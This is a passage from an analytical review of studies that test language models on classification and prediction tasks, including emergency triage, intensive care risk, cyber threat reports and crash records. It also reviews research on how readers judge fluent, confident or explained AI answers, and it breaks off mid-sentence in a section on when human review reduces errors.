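In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Doctors had triaged these patients on arrival using a five-level urgency scale. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. They had to choose an urgency level and a clinic, and decide whether the hospital should admit the patient.

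The researchers measured agreement with the doctors by Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model and a doctor agree on 70% of patients and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. The urgency scores use a weighted kappa, in which an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. The table shows the three models that agreed most with the doctors on urgency, and GPT-5 Instant, which agreed least.

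| Model | Urgency (weighted kappa) | Clinic (kappa) | Admission (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 0.615 | about 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 0.597 | about 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 0.619 | about 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 0.229 | below 0.10 |

The best model depended on the task. Among patients for whom all three leading models gave valid answers, DeepSeek was significantly better at judging urgency and Claude at predicting admission. This comparison excludes the 9.6% of DeepSeek's replies that did not fit the required format. In a working hospital, someone would have to triage those 3,794 patients by hand.

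The models generally chose a more urgent level than the doctors, but some underestimated the need for admission. GPT-5 Instant predicted admission for fewer than 25% of the patients whom the doctors admitted and about 15% of those they did not, so its predictions were almost no help in telling the two groups apart. For Claude, the figures were about 75% and 24%.

Claude was good at choosing a clinic when the symptoms pointed to one part of the body, with an F1 score of 0.872 for eye patients. It scored only 0.185 for the shock room, which takes patients in immediate danger. This is worrying for triage, though overlapping labels may explain part of it, because a heart attack patient could fit both cardiology and the shock room. Claude scored 0.018 for orthopaedics. A model that can recognise an eye problem can surely recognise a broken bone, so this hospital probably records many bone injuries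 under another clinic.

The doctors' decisions are also an imperfect standard. Unlike the models, the doctors could see the patients. Nedos and colleagues did not follow up on the patients, so when a model disagreed with a doctor, nobody knows which was right. They also did not measure how well two doctors agree on the same patient, which would show how high a kappa one can reasonably expect.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger standard. Three senior doctors labelled each case without seeing the nurse's decision. The study compared nurses with three kinds of model on visits in Lille from June to December 2024. The best model, URGENTIAPARSE, had an F1 score of 0.900, compared with 0.731 and 0.618 for the other two models and 0.303 for the nurses. The paper classes URGENTIAPARSE as a large language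 model, but it writes no text. It uses FlauBERT, a small network, to turn French text into numbers, and passes these to a conventional classifier.

The score of 0.900 is almost certainly too high, because it seems to include the patients used to train the model. The paper reports severe overfitting, which means that the model had learned its training cases instead of a rule that works on new ones. It was right on all the training patients but scored only about 0.5 on the 131 validation patients. Since 80% of the patients were in the training set, the average over everyone is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which matches the published figure. The published margin of error also fits a sample of all 657 patients and is much too narrow for 131.

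On new patients, the model may have been no better than a rule that always picks the most common urgency level, which covered 54% of cases. The study is not good evidence that the model triages better than nurses. The 657 patients were only 0.9% of those who came to the department, because the researchers needed recordings from volunteer nurses. Only four of the patients were in the most urgent category.

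### A complication after brain haemorrhage

Researchers can avoid relying on a doctor's first impression by checking predictions against what later happened to the patient. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, did this for 216 intensive care patients in Turkey who had bled from a burst artery in the brain. Such bleeding can lead to delayed cerebral ischaemia, a later loss of blood supply that can cause a stroke. A panel of three doctors judged that 60 of the patients had developed it and that 15 cases were unclear.

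In May 2026, the researchers had GPT-5.5 Thinking estimate each patient's risk from the data for day 1, then from days 1 and 3, and then from days 1, 3 and 5. Two intensive care specialists made the same predictions. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.703 to 0.747 and the specialists' from 0.712 to 0.764, so the model ranked patients by risk about as well as they did.

The model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists. Of the 60 patients who developed the complication, it had rated 7 as low risk on day 1 data, 3 with day 3 added and 2 with day 5 added. One specialist rated 7 to 9 of them as low risk, and the other 10 to 14. But the model also gave fewer low-risk ratings overall, in 22% of its assessments compared with about 40% for the specialists. Among patients who never developed the complication, it rated 30.5% as low risk and the specialists about 53%. The specialists could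 have missed fewer cases by being equally cautious, but more patients would have had scans and monitoring they did not need. Whether that would be better depends on how serious each kind of error is, as in the rule for weighing misses against false alarms.

For each patient, the model gave a percentage risk of the complication and a percentage confidence in that estimate, but only the risk estimate was useful. The risk estimates were fairly well calibrated, although somewhat too high once the model had data from day 5. Their Brier score was 0.183 to 0.189, better than the 0.21 from giving every patient the average risk of 30%. The model's confidence averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong.

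The main result does not prove that the model equals a specialist. The criterion for "not inferior" allowed the model's AUROC to be up to 0.10 lower than the specialists'. The specialists chose among four ranges of probability, whereas the model could give any whole percentage. When Ay and colleagues put the model's answers into the same four ranges, its AUROC on day 1 fell to 0.666 and no longer met the criterion. A simple score for brain swelling on the first scan had an AUROC of 0.716 by itself, and the model was not significantly better than that score at any stage.

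The apparent improvement with more data is doubtful too. Sixteen patients already had signs of the complication on record by day 5, so some predictions were made after the event. Among the patients without such signs, the model's AUROC rose only from 0.706 on day 1 to 0.710 with all the data. The study also left out patients who died before day 5, who had been much sicker at the start.

### Comparison with locally trained classifiers

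A hospital that has years of labelled records can train a conventional classifier instead of prompting a language model. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on records from two US hospitals. The task at Vanderbilt was to predict whether a patient would go home within 24 hours. The task at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston was to predict from triage data whether an emergency patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. The conventional method was gradient-boosted trees, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The language models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

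| Method | Going home: AUROC | Going home: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The trees were far better on both tasks. GPT-4's probabilities for going home were no better than a forecast of 50% for every patient, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Including up to five similar patients and their outcomes in the prompt improved GPT-4's ranking only slightly, but noticeably improved its Brier score for intensive care.

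GPT-3.5's low Brier score of 0.060 for intensive care is little evidence that it could identify the patients who needed it. If 6% of patients need intensive care, a program that gives everyone a probability of zero also scores 0.06, but it misses all of those patients. GPT-3.5's AUROC of 0.517 shows that it ranked patients barely better than chance. GPT-4 ranked them better but had a much worse Brier score, probably because it gave many patients probabilities that were far too high.

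The going-home task was especially hard for a language model. Much of the input came from logs of how staff had used the hospital's software, and a model has to learn from local data how that activity relates to patients going home. GPT-4 had either no examples or five to learn from, compared with thousands for the trees.

Newer models do better, at least when they are given doctors' and nurses' notes. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2026) tested 15 language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, against conventional classifiers and small text classifiers. Using notes from the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.908 and no training on the task. GatorTron, a text classifier trained for the task, reached 0.880. The paper concludes that language models now decisively outperform such classifiers on notes, but this test set contained only 200 patients,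 20 of whom died. With so few deaths, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

The models scored even higher on discharge summaries, at up to 0.979 for death in hospital, but doctors write these summaries after the outcome. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased", but the rest of the text can still reveal what happened, so the scores measure how well the models read the summaries rather than how well they predict outcomes.

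Given enough training data, conventional methods still outperform language models on tables of measurements. With the full training set, the best conventional method predicted death with an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.813 for GPT-5. With only ten training patients, the best conventional method reached 0.800, while GPT-4o with a carefully designed prompt and examples reached 0.860. A language model may be the better choice when few patient records are available, as with a new disease or at a small clinic.

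Five clinicians also rated explanations from the best language model for each task, and better predictions did not bring higher ratings. Models predicted readmission much better from notes than from tables, with AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.657 for GPT-5. Yet the clinicians rated the explanations based on notes lower out of 5, for accuracy and safety (2.80 against 3.60) and for clarity and usefulness (3.13 against 4.05). Someone who chose between the notes and tables systems by their explanations would probably have picked the worse predictor.

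Checking the facts in an explanation was more useful. The clinicians found factual errors, such as an illness the patient did not have, in the explanations for 28% of the 60 false alarms they examined and for none of the 39 correct predictions. A doctor who compared each explanation with the record could have caught some of the false alarms. The clinicians examined only one missed case, which is too few to say whether explanations for missed cases contain similar errors.

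### Live use in Kenyan clinics

None of these tests shows whether a model improves care. Better evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers see patients on their own. Penda's earlier reminders came from fixed decision trees that covered only some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied their replacement, AI Consult, in which a language model checks the clinician's record at key points in a visit and flags possible problems by severity, leaving the final decision to the clinician. The tool activates only when there might be an error, because people start to ignore warnings when there are too many (alert fatigue).

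According to OpenAI, which took part, the study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, so most errors remained. Fewer errors also do not necessarily mean that patients recover better.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it, although the clinicians with the tool kept better records and planned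 treatment better.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference between them has a margin of error of at least 0.6 percentage points. A 16% reduction in treatment failures would be only 0.3 points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size or a similarly small harm. Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits. One clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her notice a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and the benefit of such an early referral may appear only months later.

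Both studies tested clinicians and software together. They do not show how often the model's own warnings were right, so a hospital cannot use the results to decide how much to trust a single alert.

### Reports of cyber-attacks

Security analysts read long reports to find out who carried out an attack and which weaknesses they used. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 such reports. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas several earlier studies with better results had used sentences or paragraphs of 18 to 106 words. A full report often mentions other groups and older attacks, which a model can confuse with the group and attack it was asked to identify.

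The models had to extract the attacking group, the campaign (the group and its starting date), the software flaws the group exploited and how it got in, such as through an email with a malicious link. The researchers tried a plain prompt, a prompt with worked examples, and fine-tuning, which means further training on the task. They used 70% of the data, about 245 reports, for the worked examples and fine-tuning, and tested these two methods on the rest. The table shows F1 scores and expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models whose token probabilities they could obtain.

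| Item | F1, plain | F1, examples | F1, fine-tuned | ECE, plain | ECE, examples | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Group | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Software flaw | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Way in | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Examples and fine-tuning each helped with one item and mostly hurt the others. Accuracy and calibration sometimes moved in opposite directions. Examples made GPT-4o better at finding software flaws but worse calibrated on them, and fine-tuning did the reverse. A security team that added examples and checked only the F1 score would not notice that the confidence scores had become less reliable.

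Some of the published numbers look wrong. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral have identical precision, recall and F1 on every item, which is very unlikely for two models from different companies. However, Gemini's separate results show a similar mix of gains and losses, with F1 rising from 0.71 to 0.87 for the way in and falling from 0.77 to 0.61 for campaigns. The calibration figures also need caution. In a second task, GPT-4o had to recall facts about a group from its name and a description, and the fine-tuned version has a Brier score of 1.00 and an ECE of 0.87 for the way in. A Brier score of 1.00 is possible only if confidence was as wrong as possible every time, and then ECE would also be 1.00.

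The title calls the models unreliable partly because their answers varied. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, with settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible, and calculated a range for the average score. The widest range was 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 for recall, which is small compared with the error rates. But a stable average doesn't prove that individual answers were stable. If a model finds flaw A and misses flaw B in one run, then does the opposite in the next, its score is the same both times, but the company patches a different flaw.

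Missed items are the more serious problem. With a plain prompt, even the best models missed 10% of the software flaws. The study did not test human analysts or conventional software on the same reports, so it does not show whether a security team would miss fewer flaws without these models. All of the models tested are now old.

### Police reports of fatal crashes

Newer models did not clearly beat simple rules on police reports. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on short police descriptions of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models filled in six fields, such as collision type and road surface condition, and could answer "unknown". The researchers compared the answers with the official database, and also tested a program that always chose the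 most common code and another that looked for keywords such as "head-on".

| Method | Share of fields answered | Agreement, all fields | Agreement, answered fields | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common code | 100% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 0.000 |
| Keyword rules | 67.2% | 57.1% | about 85% | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 43.2% | 38.5% | 88.7% | 0.275 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.4% | 28.0% | 94.5% | 0.237 |
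| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.1% | 22.7% | 89.8% | 0.098 |

Overall agreement is low mainly because the models abstained by answering "unknown". The descriptions averaged 35 words, and many probably did not mention the light or the road surface. The models were instructed to rely on the text, so "unknown" would be the right answer in those cases, but the comparison counted it as a disagreement. The official records list 97.9% of the crashes as unrelated to a work zone, so a model that answers "unknown" because the officer did not mention one disagrees with nearly all of them.

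The ranking changes if the scoring penalizes errors more than abstentions. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a confidence threshold of 80% deducts 4 points for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5 would then average 0.21 points per field, GPT-5.5 High 0.19 and the keyword rules 0.17, while always choosing the most common code would score −0.18. The language models would score only slightly higher than the keyword rules, which cost almost nothing to run.

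The models did better on facts that the crash descriptions usually contain. GPT-5.5 High matched the database on the type of collision in 78.8% of crashes, whereas always choosing the most common code would have matched 54.5%. All six models gave the same specific type of collision for about 45% of crashes, and in those cases their answer matched the database 96% of the time. In the radiology test, by contrast, models often gave the same wrong answer. This may be because a crash description usually contains the answer, whereas a radiology question requires knowledge that several models may lack.

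The official codes are not independent of the text, because the same officer may have written the description and filled in the form. That could make agreement higher than it would be with an independent check. The database can also contain errors. The researchers uploaded a whole year of descriptions at a time and ran each batch once, so the results may differ for a model that reads one report at a time.

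### When task-specific training helps

Prompting depends on what a model already learned from general text, and for some labels that is very little. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models called Lang1 on web text and 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. In tests of copies saved during this training, reading comprehension improved steadily, but without further training on the tasks, the models stayed close to chance at predicting outcomes such as readmission or a refused insurance claim. This is direct evidence that a model can get better at reading text, even hospital text, without getting better at a classification task based on it.

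Fine-tuning on records with known outcomes improved performance. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 had an average AUROC of 0.852 over five tasks, and a general model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.805. Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.725 and GPT-4o 0.595. The test patients came from a later period than the training data, which makes this a more realistic test than a random split.

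The exception was death in hospital, which DeepSeek-R1 predicted with an AUROC of 0.942 without training on the task, almost as high as Lang1's 0.959. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published medical texts already describe the signs that a patient may die. Whether an insurer will refuse a claim depends more on local practice. Training should therefore help most when the label depends on facts or conventions that seldom appear in public text. The readmission results do not settle this, because several models in the study by Zhu and colleagues predicted readmission well without training. That study tested only 200 patients and counted deaths soon after discharge as readmissions, so its figures are hard to compare with those of Jiang and colleagues.

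Fine-tuned Lang1 was also well calibrated on all five tasks, as theory gives reason to expect. When each training text ends with the recorded outcome, log loss pushes the model's probabilities towards how often that outcome occurs in similar patients, which is what a hospital needs to know.

Confidence was also informative in a model for road crashes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on records from Washington State and Illinois to create TrafficSafe. They used 70% of the 58,903 crashes for training. The model predicts the number of people injured, the severity and the type of crash. Each possible answer has its own new token, so the token's probability can serve directly as confidence, without being split among synonyms.

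TrafficSafe was more accurate when it was more confident. When it predicted the number of injured people in Washington with confidence above 0.40, it was right more than 65% of the time, and above 0.60 it was right more than 80% of the time. The model was therefore somewhat underconfident. Of the Illinois crashes that it labelled fatal with confidence above 0.60, 97.6% were fatal, but this figure does not account for the fatal crashes it missed.

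The comparison with conventional classifiers is less convincing. The paper reports that TrafficSafe's F1 scores were 42% higher on average, but four of the six conventional classifiers have identical scores for injuries in Washington, the same scores a program would get by always predicting the most common answer. Setting up the conventional classifiers better might have narrowed the gap. For severity in Washington, the best conventional method was right in 62.8% of cases and TrafficSafe in 64.8%. In Illinois, the difference was larger, at 45.4% against 57.8%.

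The crash records may also have contained clues to the outcomes. A positive alcohol reading sharply raised TrafficSafe's estimate of the risk of a severe crash, even when the reading was below the legal limit. If police test drivers more often after a death, the presence of a reading partly indicates the outcome. The model would then be good at classifying completed records but much less useful to a dispatcher judging a crash from the first call.

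Fine-tuning made calibration worse on most items in the threat reports, so it does not always improve it. The amount of data may explain why results differ between studies. Mezzi and colleagues had about 245 reports for training and the Lille researchers had 526 patients, compared with about 41,000 crashes for TrafficSafe and up to 362,259 discharge notes for Lang1. A large model can memorise a few hundred cases and become certain of answers it has not learned to work out. The form of the answer could matter too. Mezzi and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an item, whereas TrafficSafe needed only one token. No study has varied these factors separately.

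Even a large training set can contain too few of the cases that matter. In *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*, Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to crashes in Tennessee, where only 0.53% are fatal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 14,000 randomly chosen crashes, 69 of them fatal. On new crashes it was 81.4% accurate, but always answering "no apparent injury" would have been right 78.8% of the time. Its F1 score for fatal crashes was 17.4%, though this figure is very uncertain because the test set contained only ten fatal crashes. When they trained and tested another copy on the same crashes, that score was 98.5%, so the model could memorise fatal crashes without learning to recognise new ones.

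They then trained a model on 2,302 crashes at each of the five levels of severity. Its F1 score for fatal crashes was 65.9%, but one crash in five in the test set was fatal, compared with about one in 190 on Tennessee's roads. If the model catches 66% of fatal crashes and 66% of its "fatal" labels in the balanced test are right, which would give about the same F1 score, it wrongly labels about 8.5% of the other crashes as fatal. Among 10,000 crashes on Tennessee's roads, about 53 would be fatal. The model would catch about 35 of them but could also label around 850 others as fatal. There would probably be fewer false alarms than this, because most crashes on the roads injure nobody and are easier to tell apart from fatal ones. As with the safety filter LLaDA-Guard, balanced training would also make the model's estimates of the probability that a crash is fatal far too high in real use.

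## How readers judge fluent answers

Developers often rely on a person to catch a classifier's mistakes, such as a nurse who reads the triage advice before acting on it. That works only if readers can tell wrong answers from right ones. Research in psychology suggests that people may take text that is easy to read as more likely to be true, which is one reason readers might miss mistakes.

### Ease of reading and truth

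Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. It depends on the reader and the display as well as the writing. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. Because colour was unrelated to whether the statements were true, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects judgements of truth.

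The usual explanation, set out in *Illusory implications* (2025), is that people notice how easily they can process a statement and take this as a sign that it is true. This would also explain the illusory truth effect, in which people rate statements as truer if they have seen them before. A competing theory is that people initially believe any idea they consider and need effort to reject it.

There is much stronger evidence that repetition makes statements seem true than that legibility does. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect of repetition at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, compared with only about 0.13 for colour in the 1999 experiment. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck,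 2025) found no effect of colour contrast in two online studies, although people read the high-contrast statements faster.

These experiments changed the colour of a statement or how often people saw it, but not how well it was written. The language model experiments below varied an answer's length, its expressions of confidence or the explanation that came with it, but none varied the quality of the prose while keeping the content the same. Processing fluency is therefore a plausible but untested reason why people might trust a well-written wrong answer.

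### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can tell how uncertain a model is. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The readers could not see the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used to measure its confidence. The models tested in the study are now old.

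| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Trivia, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only slightly better than guessing. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not significantly better at this than other readers. On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. Part of this overconfidence may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They spread them evenly over the models' confidence levels, which left GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 right only about half the time, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident.

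In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in nine styles. Each explanation began by saying that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was either long, short or limited to that statement. GPT-3.5's median long explanation had 115 words and its median short one had 34. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the statement alone. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone.

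Readers were least confident in answers worded as "not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers that paired "not sure" with a low token probability, "somewhat sure" with a middling one or "sure" with a high one. In this subset, readers' calibration and AUROC were closer to the model's. This simulation reused existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that always worded its answers this way.

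Matching the wording of the model's exam answers to its confidence helped people judge the model better, but the answers they then chose themselves were no more accurate. Most participants did not know the subjects. Across the exam experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A reviewer who correctly suspects a mistake still needs a way to find the right label.

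### Confident wording in several languages

How confident a model sounds is often a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), three models answered 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. The prompts included examples that expressed certainty or doubt, to get the models to do the same. Of the answers each model worded with strong confidence, GPT-4o got 15% wrong, Llama 3.1 70B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever the wording.

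Rathi and colleagues tested how the wording of a reply affects whether people rely on it. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who did the task in both that language and English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the start of a reply, such as "I think it's…", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. On average, they relied on 65% of the strongly worded replies, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They relied even more often on replies with no expression of confidence, such as "The answer is…". Models rarely express doubt unless prompted to, so people may be least likely to check answers written in the models' ordinary style.

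Rathi and colleagues multiplied the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong answer worded with strong confidence. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.113 × 0.663 = 7.5% in English and 0.149 × 0.789 = 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which is reasonable here because they never saw the answers. However, the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions, so the result is only a rough guide.

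Developers can't simply translate expressions of doubt from one language to another. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones such as "I think". But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that they see a hedge as a weaker sign of doubt.

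### Explanations and the detection of errors

Explanations could help readers in a way that a confident tone cannot, because readers can check the reasoning even if it doesn't reflect how the model chose its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who answered hard factual questions using prepared chatbot replies. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

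Sources can help only if they support the claim and the reader checks them. In the test on Colombian law, many of the citations did not support the models' claims. Contradictions are useful warnings, but a model can write a consistent argument for a wrong label.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each group had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

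| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper's clearest result is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they saw. The paper also concludes that explanations increase trust whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the data do not establish this. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of around 14 percentage points, which is larger than any difference found for wrong answers.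 Full reasoning also led to as many correct judgements as arguments on both sides.

A reviewer's sense of having understood an answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. When people said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% when they said it had not helped.

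### Why explanations helped with logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. In the table, recovery means that a student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

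| What students saw | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Recovery from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were more accurate than the model, which answered 60% of the questions correctly. Seeing the explanations with the answers raised students' accuracy by 24 points over seeing the answers alone. About 16 of those points came from following right answers more often, and only 8 came from correcting wrong ones. Even with the explanations, students left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

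The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing a model's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, but confidence rose only after students saw the explanation. In another experiment, with 20 people in each group, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations gave no significant gain over its answers alone, and people recovered from 16% of its errors.

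Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit questions in words. With a visual puzzle, the reader must first translate the words into shapes. Logic questions are in words and also contain all the facts needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. The engineering problems were in words and symbols, but checking a solution required knowledge that most participants lacked.

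The type of explanation may also have mattered. Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 comment on all four options, so students could read about the right option even when the model chose another. This can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations also covered every option and helped much less. The puzzles and logic questions also involved different models, so the study can't isolate the effect of the task. The recovery rate of 47.5% is based on only four wrong answers, which may have been unusually easy or hard to spot.

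If explanations help mainly when readers can check them, they should help some reviewers more than others. A content moderator has the message and the policy to check against, much as a student has the text of a logic question. A nurse has the patient's record, but must also know that a raised carbon dioxide level during an asthma attack is dangerous. A patient at home may have neither the test result nor that knowledge.

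### Members of the public with medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or health websites. The experiment took place between August and October 2024.

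| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care and significantly better at naming conditions. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between people and models on conditions, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists many has more chances to be right. This problem affects the comparison with the control group less.

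The table shows that some information was lost before the model gave its advice. Given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation they did so in about two thirds of cases. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person later added what was missing in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

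People also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

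Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. The models' scores on related medical exam questions had little connection with how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. Newer models may ask better questions, but a hospital would have to test them with real users to find out.

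### When human review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on how often reviewers keep right labels as well as how often they correct wrong ones. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of right labels that reviewers keep and r the share of wrong labels that they correct. Review reduces the number of errors only if

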